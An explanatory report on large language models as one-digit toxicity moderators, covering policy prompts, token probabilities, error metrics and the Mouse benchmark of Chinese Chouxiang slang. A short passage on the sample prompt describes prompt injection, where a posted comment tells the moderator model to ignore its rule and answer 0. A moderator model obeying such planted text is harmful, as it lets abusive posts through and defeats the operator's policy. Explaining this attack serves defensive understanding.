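# Using large language models as content moderators: binary toxicity labels, output constraints and their failure modes

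## How a language model is asked to label a post

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules, and removing or restricting posts that break them. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software makes most of the initial decisions, while human moderators handle appeals and unclear cases. In the past few years, some operators have begun to use large language models for this work. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and it can follow instructions in ordinary language. The operator gives the model a rule and a post and asks whether the post breaks the rule. In the simplest version, the model answers with a single digit, 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic.

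### From word lists to written rules

The first automatic moderators compared posts with lists of banned words. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, liken these filters to a digital "find and replace". The filters caught only exact matches, so a user could get past them by changing a letter.

Trained classifiers came next. Human annotators labelled thousands of posts, and training adjusted a model's parameters until its outputs matched their labels. This kind of classifier is fast and cheap to run, and it can handle wording that isn't on any list. However, it never receives the rule, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It infers a boundary from what the posts marked unsafe have in common, so an operator who changes the rule has to collect new labels and train again.

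The best known of these classifiers is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. Other programs send it a short text, and it returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It is free and covers 18 languages, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, and they argue that researchers relied on it more than its design allowed. Jigsaw normalised the score against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of comments with that score on a real forum are toxic. Research teams chose their own cut-offs, often without reporting them. Jigsaw also retrained the model without assigning version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts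 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI capabilities have evolved, and Jigsaw offers users no direct help in moving to another tool. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) describe the closure as part of a wider shift towards language models that are given the policy as text.

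A policy prompt is a moderation rule in ordinary language, which the operator sends to the model with each post. If the prompt contains no labelled examples and the model has had no training for the task, the method is called zero-shot. Some operators use a general-purpose model. Others use a guard model, which is a language model trained specifically to label content as safe or unsafe, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma. With either kind of model, changing the rule can be as simple as editing a sentence.

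### A prompt, line by line

An invented prompt for a video-game forum might run as follows:

> 1. You are a content moderator for a video-game forum.
> 2. A comment is toxic if it insults, threatens or demeans a person or a group. Harsh criticism of a game, a company or a decision is not toxic.
> 3. First put any slang, abbreviation or disguised spelling into plain language. Then decide whether the comment is meant as an insult, a joke, a complaint or self-deprecation.
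> 4. Comment: "patch 4 ate my save file AGAIN. whoever tested this should be fed to the final boss"
> 5. Answer with one digit and nothing else: 1 if the comment is toxic, 0 if it is not.

Researchers at Meta use much the same structure. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) form the prompt by joining an instruction, a policy and a piece of content. Their sample prompt also includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, none of which appear in the forum prompt.

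**The role** (line 1) names the setting, because a remark that breaks one community's rules may be ordinary talk in another. The model may still misapply those rules. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the names, descriptions and rules of 95 Reddit communities and asked which comments it would remove. For one community devoted to adult images, 68% of its errors were false alarms (acceptable comments that it flagged), often over the sexual content that members go there to share.

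**The rule** (line 2) defines toxicity. In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate comments for toxicity with and without a definition. Without one, recall (the share of toxic comments the model caught) fell from 0.84 to 0.13. The comments it still flagged were more often toxic, so it was apparently flagging mainly the most blatant cases.

Writing a rule that a model will apply as intended is still partly a craft. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) draw on their time running safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook to recommend headings and bold type, narrow categories, and a definition for every important term. They warn that if a policy leaves "protected group" undefined, a model may overlook gender or treat hobbyists as a protected group. They also advise listing what falls just outside each category, preferably before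 what falls inside it, and putting the most common categories first, because models tend to sort a post into the first category that fits. They give no measurements to support this advice. OpenAI, introducing a set of ready-made policies on teenage safety, also said that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules.

Palla and colleagues measured the effect of wording by having GPT-4o-mini classify 2,115 playlist requests under several versions of one policy. Users of a music platform had typed the requests, and the platform's moderators had labeled them. A version with sections and bullet points scored best and a wordy one scored worst, although the meaning hardly changed. Adding substance, such as further facts and examples, raised average accuracy. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had almost identical accuracies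 of 0.7890 and 0.7897, yet the model labeled some of the same requests differently under each. Editing a policy can therefore change which posts are removed even when overall accuracy stays about the same.

The first sentence of **the steps** (line 3) is a deciphering step, which tells the model to restore coded or disguised text to plain language before judging it. The second supplies an intent taxonomy, a fixed list of purposes a post may serve. The Mouse, a benchmark of Chinese internet slang, pairs such steps with a one-digit answer. A language model writes from left to right, and each new piece of text depends on what comes before it, so the steps can help in the obvious way only if the model writes out their results before the verdict. Line 5 doesn't allow this. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) paper contains a similar prompt, in which the answer must begin with "Yes" or "No". The step-by-step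 reasoning comes afterward, so it can justify that answer but not change it.

**The post** (line 4) enters the model in the same stream of text as the instructions. A user can exploit this by writing a comment that tells the model to ignore the rule and answer 0, for example, which is called prompt injection. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) cite this as one reason to doubt that a prompt alone can govern moderation. They add that any instructions already set by the model's developer take priority over the operator's rule, so a sentence phrased as a hard rule works as one instruction among several.

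The prompt also leaves out the conversation around the post. Kumar and colleagues took 4,131 comments that GPT-3.5 had misclassified and ran them again, this time including the comment each one replied to. This corrected 35% of the errors, mostly false positives. They reran only the errors, so the study doesn't show how many correct labels would have become wrong with the added context.

**The output instruction** (line 5) is a request for only a label, so a model may still add a sentence or decline to answer. Constrained generation prevents this by using software to block every output except the permitted ones. Palla and colleagues used it to restrict their model to the listed categories. The labels 1 and 0 are conventional. The policy template that LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) provides for OpenAI's moderation model uses the same digits for "violates" and "does not violate".

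### How the digit comes out

Before a model can process the prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Call the score of the digit 0 *s0* and that of the digit 1 *s1*. If only those two answers are allowed, the token probability of a toxic verdict is

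p(1) = exp(s1) / (exp(s0) + exp(s1))

where exp(s) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the two probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the comment about the final boss gets s0 = 3 and s1 = 2. Then exp(3) is about 20.1, exp(2) is about 7.4, and p(1) is 7.4 / 27.5, or roughly 0.27. Only the gap between the scores counts: 13 and 12 would give the same result.

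Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, used this ratio with the words "Yes" and "No". The ShieldGemma team starts from the same ratio and adds two adjustable constants:

p = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood of each word, the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Raising T above 1 moves the result towards one half. α has the same effect, most strongly when the model gives both words very low probabilities. The team's published results use T = 1 and α = 0, which reduces the formula to the simple one.

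The operator needs a threshold to turn a probability into a verdict. Posts that score above it count as toxic. Liu and colleagues set theirs using a separate batch of labelled posts, choosing the value that meets a target for precision or recall. Taking the more likely digit is equivalent to setting the threshold at 0.5. With the invented scores above, the boss comment would then get the label 0.

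### Why operators want one digit

Asking for a single digit instead of an explanation saves money and time. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each additional token requires more computation, so an explanation of a few hundred tokens requires much more than a digit. In January 2024 Willner and Chakrabarti considered general-purpose models too expensive and too slow for real-time moderation. Prices have changed since then, but computation is still a constraint. In October 2025 OpenAI described its reasoning moderator as hard to scale across all of a platform's content. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the material that needs closer review, but safety reasoning has still taken as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches. A digit is also easier for the next program to store, count or act on, because the program doesn't have to find the verdict inside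 a paragraph.

A single-digit label hides how uncertain the model was. Posts with toxicity probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01 are both labeled 0, although an operator might reasonably send the first to a human. An operator with access to the scores behind the digit can recover some of this information. How far to trust those scores depends on the model's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches how often it is right, which the Safety-Flag experiments test.

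A binary label also omits the reason for the decision, so a user who appeals can't learn from it why the post was flagged, and a moderator who reviews the case has to start afresh. Nor does it show severity, since a mild jibe and a death threat both get a 1. Kumar and colleagues avoided part of this loss by asking for a rating from 1 to 10. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the median human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement. A rating also lets the operator choose the cut-off for flagging a comment. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 10 reduced the share of toxic comments GPT-4 caught from 78% to 25%, but increased the share of its flags that were correct from 71% to 94%.

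### Counting the errors

Researchers count four outcomes for a binary moderator: true positives (TP, toxic posts labelled 1), false positives (FP, harmless posts labelled 1), true negatives (TN, harmless posts labelled 0) and false negatives (FN, toxic posts labelled 0).

Suppose a forum has a million comments, of which 1% are toxic. A model with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 8,000 of the 10,000 toxic comments and misses 2,000. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless comments and passes the other 940,500. The last column of the table shows each common measure calculated from these counts.

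| Measure | In words | Formula | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 94.9% |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are toxic | TP / (TP + FP) | 13.9% |
| Recall | Share of toxic posts that the model catches | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless posts that the model flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% |
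| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.24 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | Correlation between verdicts and true labels: 1 is perfect, 0 is no relation, −1 is always wrong | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)) | 0.32 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | (po − pe) / (1 − pe) | 0.22 |

In the formula for kappa, *po* is the observed agreement, which here equals accuracy, and *pe* is the agreement expected if the model and annotators assigned labels at random, each at their usual rates. On the forum, *pe* is 0.934 because both the model and the annotators label nearly every post 0. Researchers also use kappa to measure how well two human annotators agree.

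Fewer than one flag in seven is correct, although the model catches most of the toxic comments and rarely flags a harmless one. The cause is the low base rate of toxic comments. With 99 harmless comments for each toxic one, even a small error rate on the harmless comments produces more false flags than correct ones. On a test set that is half toxic and half harmless, the same model would have a precision of 94%. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a program that answered 0 to everything would score 99% on this forum and catch no toxic comments. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help most. A rate of 0.5% would raise precision to about 62%.

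When Kumar and colleagues moved their Reddit test from a balanced sample to live decisions by moderators, who removed about 2% of comments on average, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% but precision fell from 83% to 6.2%. The fall in precision probably overstates how many flags were wrong. In an earlier study of another tool, Reddit moderators said they would have removed 95% of the comments that the tool had flagged but they had left up. Moderators are busy volunteers who miss some comments, and a correct flag on a missed comment counts as a false alarm.

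### Toxic according to whom

Every formula in the table assumes that each post has a true label, which is questionable for toxicity. Jigsaw's definition, which many researchers borrowed, covers a comment that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation instructions accepted either half of that definition on its own, so Perspective was trained on labels that did not match the published definition. They also question whether toxicity drives people away. In one experiment, removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there, which suggests that some hostility keeps users' attention.

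Datasets define toxicity differently. Wang and Chang used three, and found that one counted any offensive content as toxic while another counted only discriminatory content. A crude personal insult would be labeled toxic in the first and non-toxic in the second, so a model that gave it the same label both times would be marked wrong on one of them.

Annotators working from the same instructions disagree too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which people reached only moderate agreement on statements whose hostility was implied, and in which a rater's psychological traits predicted how many messages they called harmful. The usual remedy is to combine the ratings. Kumar and colleagues took the median of five ratings for each comment, which gives a single 1 or 0 but hides how much the raters disagreed. The human label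 is also not always better than the model's. When two raters reviewed GPT-3.5's false alarms on Reddit's world news forum, they agreed with the model in 48% of them.

Policy prompts do not settle any of this. As Hartmann and colleagues observe, they hand the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt.

### The early tests and what has changed

Wang and Chang tried zero-shot prompting with GPT-2, a small model by later standards. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for toxic and harmless posts, so that a model could not do well by always giving the more common label. Random guessing would score about 0.50. GPT-2 scored 0.55, 0.50 and 0.53 on the three datasets when asked a yes-or-no question. A plain list of swear words scored 0.55, 0.49 and 0.65, the last on a dataset whose creators had collected posts by keyword. Small changes in wording had large effects. On one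 dataset, a question about "intentional offensiveness or toxicity" scored 0.55, while a question that listed adjectives such as rude, hateful and aggressive scored 0.35.

They did somewhat better by reversing the task. They measured whether the model assigned the post a higher probability after an instruction to write something toxic or after an instruction to avoid it, rather than asking for a verdict. With a few unlabelled posts added as style samples, this method scored 0.60, 0.57 and 0.57. They suspected that a whole post gives more chances to distinguish the two cases than a single word does.

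Results a year later were better but uneven. On 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of them toxic, Kumar and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.75 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.66 and 0.64 for Perspective at its best threshold. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5. When the researchers examined 100 of GPT-4's misses, the largest group contained no direct insult or threat, as in "There is hunger and illiteracy in the land. Only in Nigeria." Another 23 were comments GPT-4 had treated as sarcasm or humour. In the work on Reddit rules, results also changed between model versions, a problem already seen with Perspective. With the same prompts and comments, median recall fell from 63% to 40% between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5.

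Those models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The bigger change is that developers now train models to apply a written policy, whereas earlier users had to rely on general-purpose models. Liu and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Their models, trained on a few hundred examples, often matched or beat models trained conventionally on tens of thousands.

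OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test that suggests how much such training helps. A model received several policies at once and earned credit only if it judged the content correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model. Under this scoring, a model can score below 50% even if most of its individual labels are correct.

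OpenAI concedes that the older technique, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels, can still outperform its policy-reading model. Language models also err in different directions. In research that Kath and colleagues review, models trained chiefly to follow instructions labelled too few posts abusive, while models tuned on human preferences, including GPT-3.5, labelled too many. Yet on the Reddit rules, about 87% of GPT-3.5's errors were failures to flag posts that broke the rules. An operator cannot tell from a model's name which way it will err under a particular policy, and has to test that policy on posts from the forum where it will apply.

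## The Mouse benchmark: one digit for Chinese internet slang

Moderation policies are hard to test on some forums because outsiders cannot read the posts. In Chouxiang, a style of Chinese internet slang, people spell words with emoji, digits and sound-alike characters, partly for fun and partly to get past filters. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, built the Mouse benchmark from such sentences and tested fourteen language models on it. In one of its six tasks, moderation, the model gives its verdict as a single digit, and the prompt includes a deciphering step and an intent step. Lin and colleagues also tested deciphering and intent as separate tasks, so a reader can compare the models' verdicts with their ability to carry out those steps.

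### From abuse to everyday humour

*Chouxiang* means "abstract". Lin and colleagues trace the name to Li Gan, a streamer on the Chinese site Douyu, who used the word as a catchphrase for anything baffling. The vocabulary comes more from his friend Sun Xiaochuan. According to The China Project's *‘Your mom is dead’*, Sun began streaming video games on Li's channel in 2015. He was not especially good at them, and he answered critics with inventive insults in Sichuanese slang, which soon became the main reason people watched. A recording of one five-minute outburst spread so widely that viewers called it the "Chouxiang Bible".

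Sun's profanity set off automatic filters, so his followers replaced the banned words when they quoted him. They used a horse emoji for "mother", because the Chinese words for both are pronounced *ma* with different tones, and shortened *ni ma sile* ("your mom is dead") to NMSL.

This kind of substitution is easy in Chinese because many characters share a pronunciation. Most people also type by sound, entering a word in Latin letters and choosing from the characters and emoji that the software suggests. Sixth Tone's *How Emojis Have Become a Language Within a Language in China* (2026) gives the example of *yao wanle* ("it's doomed"), which brings up a pill emoji because *yaowan* means "pill". When platforms tightened their keyword filters in the late 2010s, users wrote a shark (*shayu*) for "kill" (*sha*) and a peach (*tao*) for the first syllable of Taobao, a shopping site that rival platforms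 did not want mentioned. One emoji can stand for several words, so a filter that bans it can also remove harmless comments. The horse means "mother" in a curse, but under a useful post it can mean "marked", a way of showing interest.

The style has since lost much of its aggression. Lin and colleagues describe it as a neutral code that young people use for jokes and self-deprecation, and Sixth Tone reports that people with no link to the subculture now use emoji puns to liven up ordinary comments. Some people still use it to avoid notice, though not necessarily to hide abuse. *Making Sense of Nonsense* (2026), a Duke University thesis, describes queer influencers on Douyin and RedNote who use the trend to navigate surveillance.

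A moderator who correctly deciphers an insult may still misread the writer's intent. In 2018, Sun's followers persuaded fans of the singer Cai Xukun that NMSL stood for an English phrase of support, and the fans posted it in group chats to encourage him. A moderator would need to know who wrote these messages and why to recognize that they were friendly.

### What the benchmark contains

Mouse has 1,099 items. Lin and colleagues found some by keyword search on Weibo, Bilibili, Baidu Tieba and other Chinese platforms, and recruited fluent users of Chouxiang to write more. Each item pairs a sentence with a translation into standard Chinese and labels for its type of disguise, its intent and its toxicity. Eighteen native speakers who use Chouxiang labelled the items. Three of them judged each item independently, and the majority label was used.

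Three votes always produce a majority on a yes-or-no label such as toxicity. On intent, which has eight categories, the three annotators could each choose a different one. Lin and colleagues do not explain how they settled such cases or report how often the annotators agreed. Four long-standing members of the relevant online communities later reviewed the whole set and found the toxicity label appropriate for 94% of items. Unless the team corrected the rest, about 66 labels are open to dispute, and even a perfect moderator would score a few points below 100%.

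The disguises fall into three component types, which a single sentence can combine.

| Component type | How it works | Examples from Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Homophonic | A character, digit or emoji stands for a word that sounds like it or like its name | *zhu bao* for *zhu bo*, "streamer" |
| Visual | The writer splits a character into its parts, turns text upside down, or uses an emoji for something it resembles | a skull for "bone" in a phrase meaning "scatter your ashes" |
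| Semantic | An emoji stands for the thing it shows, or a dialect form replaces the standard one | a banana in "step on a banana peel"; Sichuanese *gun cu ke* for *gun chu qu*, "get out" |

One item, which means "Young man, are you out of your mind?", is hard to decipher because it contains four substitutions. A flame emoji gives *huo*, "fire", which sounds like the middle syllable of "young man". The character for "juice", *zhi*, replaces the last syllable, *zi*. A circled 8, *ba*, replaces *bu*, "not". A chilli pepper is *lajiao*, whose first syllable, *la*, suggests the grammatical particle *le*. In Lin and colleagues' example of a failed translation, the model took the symbols literally and missed the words they sound like, so it wrote "little flame", kept the 8 and ended with "spicy".

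The intent classes are comment (including complaint and praise), emotional expression, general statement, sexualised reference, joke or meme, group identity, urging, and other. The boundaries between them are loose, and Lin and colleagues label the sentence about the young man a comment in one example and a joke or meme in their diagram of the tasks. The taxonomy also has no separate class for insults or self-deprecation, although the toxicity prompt depends on distinguishing the two.

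### The toxicity prompt

The prompt casts the model as a content safety expert and explains the three component types. It then gives three steps, which in shortened form are:

1. **Decipher the text.** Restore initials such as NMSL, sound-alikes such as *caonima* (literally "grass mud horse", which sounds like a curse about someone's mother), characters split up to avoid filters, and emoji that stand for words.
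2. **Analyse the intent.** Decide what the restored text is really meant to do in its current context.
3. **Classify it.** Abuse, personal attacks, hate speech, violent threats, sexual harassment and "extremely malicious sarcasm" are toxic. Normal communication, statements of fact, jokes without malice, self-deprecation and positive content are non-toxic.

The model must answer with 0 or 1 and nothing else, not even a punctuation mark.

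Naming the harmless categories follows Willner and Chakrabarti's advice to spell out what falls just outside a rule. The exemption for self-deprecation includes two mild examples, "dying of laughter" and "I am so weak". However, sarcasm that is malicious but not extremely so fits neither the toxic nor the harmless list, so the instructions don't settle how a model should label it. The annotators worked from their own written guidelines, which the paper does not reproduce, so some of the models' errors may come from differences between the two sets of instructions.

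The second step refers to the current context, but the model sees only one sentence, with no thread, author or previous message. The first step may also lead the model to treat disguise itself as a sign of abuse, since its examples of disguised words are insults or refer to killing. Lin and colleagues tested only one version of the prompt, so they cannot rule this out.

The steps also can't be checked, because the prompt tells the model to carry them out "internally" and the model outputs only one digit, with no restored sentence or stated intent. The model may still do something similar while processing the text. For example, the numbers that represent a horse emoji inside the model could come to reflect the meaning "mother" before it produces any output. But the model could just as well skip the steps and react to a few suspicious symbols, and the 0 or 1 wouldn't show which it had done.

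Some models can write out reasoning in a separate stage before the visible answer, which would make the word "internally" more literal. GPT-5.2 probably did not do so here. Lin and colleagues report using a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose its most likely token each time. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning stage is off, which is the default. OpenAI advises users to have the model outline its steps before answering when that stage is off, but the Mouse prompt forbids this.

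It is less clear whether Doubao-Seed-1.8, a model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, reasoned before answering. Documentation from Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service, describes a deep-thinking mode that is on by default. If the mode applied to Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Lin and colleagues left it on, the model could work through the steps in writing, and its scores are not a fair measure of how well it does when it outputs only a digit.

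Testing whether the steps help would require running the same items with and without them, and with and without the ban on explanation. Lin and colleagues made neither comparison, though the label-only experiments in the next section make the second one on other data.

### Accuracy, F1 and the model that flags everything

Lin and colleagues tested five large models through their makers' online services and ran nine smaller ones on their own machines. All the models date from 2025, and several of the makers have since released stronger ones. The table shows the five large models and five of the smaller ones. The first three columns of figures are the paper's published scores, and this report calculates the last two from those scores, as explained below.

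| Model | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | Recall (calculated) | False-alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 0.751 | 0.687 | 0.500 | 60% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.731 | 0.728 | 0.471 | 79% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.404 | 78% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.655 | 0.683 | 0.349 | 82% | 48% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.292 | 82% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.605 | 0.637 | 0.243 | 76% | 53% |
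| Qwen3-14B | 0.656 | 0.626 | 0.308 | 63% | 32% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.541 | 0.645 | 0.194 | 92% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.470 | 0.632 | 0.107 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.573 | 0.225 | 0.126 | 14% | 6% |

Lin and colleagues call performance on this task "acceptable". The best model is right about three times in four, but always answering 0 would be right more than half the time. It is hard to say how far the best model falls short of human performance, because no one outside the annotation process took the toxicity test. Lin and colleagues compared models with people only on the cloze task, which involves picking the line that best completes a conversation. Three people who knew the subculture scored 95% and two who did not scored 64%, compared with 78% for Doubao-Seed-1.8 and 56% for GPT-5.2. The groups are tiny, but the gap suggests that cultural knowledge matters a great deal.

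F1 is a poor guide to these results. Qwen3-4B has a higher F1 (0.632) than Qwen3-14B, even though its accuracy is below one half. It labels almost every sentence toxic, so it misses no toxic sentences, and nearly half of its toxic labels are correct because nearly half the sentences are toxic. A program that labelled every sentence toxic would have an F1 of about 0.625 on this dataset.

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) illustrates the same problem with an invented medical test that identifies 47 of 50 sick patients but only 5 of 50 healthy ones. Its F1 is a respectable 0.66 because the formula leaves out true negatives, which here are the healthy people correctly identified. Its MCC, which uses all four outcomes, is 0.07, close to guessing. Qwen3-4B's 0.107 is nearly as low. Qwen3-1.7B has almost the same MCC but fails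 in the opposite way, by calling nearly everything harmless.

### Recovering the misses and false alarms

Readers can use accuracy, F1 and the MCC together to work out how many errors were misses and how many were false alarms, although accuracy and F1 do not show this directly.

Let TP, FP and FN be shares of all items. The two kinds of error, FP and FN, must add up to 1 − accuracy. Putting that sum into the formula for F1 gives

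F1 = 2TP / (2TP + 1 − accuracy)

and solving for the true positives gives

TP = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly flagged 36% of all items (TP = 0.728 × 0.269 / (2 × 0.272) = 0.360). Calculating recall also requires the share of items that are toxic. Lin and colleagues describe the toxicity data as balanced but do not give that share.

By the same formula, Qwen3-4B's true positives are 45.5% of all items, so at least that share must be toxic. A toxic share of 45.5%, or about 500 of the 1,099 items, also reproduces the published MCCs of all fourteen models to within 0.01. An even split between toxic and non-toxic items would give Doubao-Seed-1.8 an MCC of 0.55 instead of the published 0.50.

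Harmful items made up 0.455 of the total. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 0.360 of the total, a recall of 79%, and missed the other 0.095. Its total error was 0.269, so the remaining 0.174 was false alarms. Dividing that by the harmless share, 0.545, gives a false-alarm rate of 32%. Rounding in the published scores could move these rates by about a percentage point.

The leading models differ in the errors they make. Doubao-Seed-1.8 missed about 200 toxic sentences and wrongly flagged about 74 harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed about 104 and wrongly flagged about 191, and GPT-5.2 missed about 111 and wrongly flagged about 225. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are two points apart in accuracy, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 tends to under-flag while DeepSeek-V3.2 tends to over-flag. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest F1 because of its higher recall, while Doubao-Seed-1.8 scores better on accuracy and MCC.

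The two models may distinguish toxic from harmless sentences about equally well, with Doubao-Seed-1.8 having a higher threshold for answering 1. Lin and colleagues report only the digits, but token probabilities would help to settle this. They would let researchers set each model's threshold to produce the same false-alarm rate and then compare recall.

A false-alarm rate of 32% or 38% would be unworkable on most forums, and even Doubao-Seed-1.8's 12% would be a problem. On a forum with a million comments, all in Chouxiang and 1% of them toxic, the model would catch about 6,000 toxic comments and wrongly flag about 122,000 harmless ones. An ordinary Chinese platform would probably have fewer false alarms, because most of its comments are in plainer language and should be easier to judge. A community of Chouxiang users could expect results closer to this estimate, and those users would bear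 most of the mistaken removals.

Lin and colleagues suggest that earlier research, which treated this slang mainly as a form of toxicity, has made models more sensitive to toxic features. The high false-alarm rates are consistent with that explanation, but the abusive examples in the prompt could explain them equally well. Lin and colleagues do not show which harmless sentences the models flagged or break down the toxicity errors by intent, so it is unknown whether jokes caused more false alarms than complaints did. Even a breakdown by intent would not isolate self-deprecation, because the taxonomy has no separate category for it, although the prompt explicitly exempts it.

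### Right verdicts without the steps

The separate tests measure how well the models perform the steps individually. Each test has its own prompt, which again forbids explanation. In the translation test, which corresponds to deciphering, the model rewrites the sentence in standard Chinese. A response scores 2 points if it matches the reference in meaning and key terms, 1 if it keeps the essential information, and 0 if it loses the meaning or just copies the original.

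DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with 44.9% of its translations scored as perfect, compared with 40.8% for Doubao-Seed-1.8 and 39.7% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored all the translations, including its own. On a sample of 150 items, its scores agreed closely with those of human experts, with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.8 to 0.9. This makes a gross error unlikely, but a slight bias towards its own wording could still explain a lead of a few points.

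Only about 8% or 9% of the leading models' translations earned partial credit, judging by the gap between each model's average score and its share of perfect translations. About 46% of DeepSeek-V3.2's translations scored 0, compared with about 51% for each of the other two.

Many correct verdicts must therefore be for sentences the model could not translate. Doubao-Seed-1.8 judged the toxicity of 75.1% of items correctly, but only 48.8% of its translations scored above 0. Even if it judged all of those items correctly, another 26.3% of items, about 290 sentences, had a correct verdict but a failed translation. The same calculation gives minimums of 21% for GPT-5.2 and 19% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

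Luck accounts for some of these correct labels, since a model that understands nothing will often be right when there are only two possible answers. A model may also recognise enough of a sentence to judge it without being able to restore all of it. If it detects NMSL aimed at another user, it can answer 1 without working out the emoji that follow. The meaning-selection task, which offers three possible meanings for a sentence, partly supports this explanation. Doubao-Seed-1.8 chose correctly in 94% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 82%, far above their rates of perfect translation. However, the task covers only 100 hand-picked sentences, and choosing a meaning from a list is easier than producing one.

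A third possibility, more worrying for an operator, is that the model may have learned that certain symbols often accompany abuse and may respond to them whatever the sentence means. This works as long as hostile and friendly users write differently, but fails when a friend types the same horse emoji as a bully. An operator can't tell from the one-digit answer that the model is relying on the symbols.

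Intent recognition looks even weaker. Lin and colleagues measured it by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each category so that common categories do not dominate. Random guessing among eight categories would score 0.125. Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored highest, at 0.317, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.280.

These scores are a weaker guide to the accuracy of the toxicity verdicts than they seem. A model that confuses a joke with an emotional outburst loses a point on the intent test, but may still correctly judge that neither was an attack. Complaint and praise count as the same intent, although a complaint is much more likely to be hostile. The toxicity prompt requires a judgement about malice and its target, which Mouse does not test separately. The low scores are still a reason not to trust a model's account of why someone wrote a post, should an operator want to show such accounts to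 users.

The larger model was not reliably better at these tasks. Lin and colleagues write that performance fell on most tasks between Qwen3-14B and the larger Qwen3-32B, which they attribute to "overthinking". Their table shows more mixed results, with the larger model doing worse at translation, identifying component types and toxicity accuracy, but better at intent recognition, meaning selection and the cloze task. In the toxicity test, it caught 76% of toxic sentences, compared with 63% for the smaller model, but its false-alarm rate was 53%, compared with 32%. This may reflect a lower threshold for calling something toxic rather than overthinking. The evidence for overthinking is a handful of translations in which the larger model strayed further from the text. In one, it read a simple request for a streamer to hurry up as a well-known tongue-twister.

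Models that recognised a homophonic substitution tended to translate the sentence better, but recognising a visual or semantic one did not help. Lin and colleagues found visual disguises the hardest to decipher and suspect that they require a kind of spatial reasoning that the models lack. Models were poor at naming the component types. GPT-5.2 had the best average balanced accuracy, at 0.562, when guessing would give 0.5.

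Every model also translated toxic items, the ones a moderator most needs to understand, worse than harmless ones. Lin and colleagues think this may be because people disguise abuse more thoroughly to evade moderation. Training may also contribute, because developers train many models to avoid offensive language. A model might decipher a vicious insult correctly but translate it politely, and so lose points for meaning. Reading the translations would help to separate the two explanations, since a softened insult looks different from a misread one.

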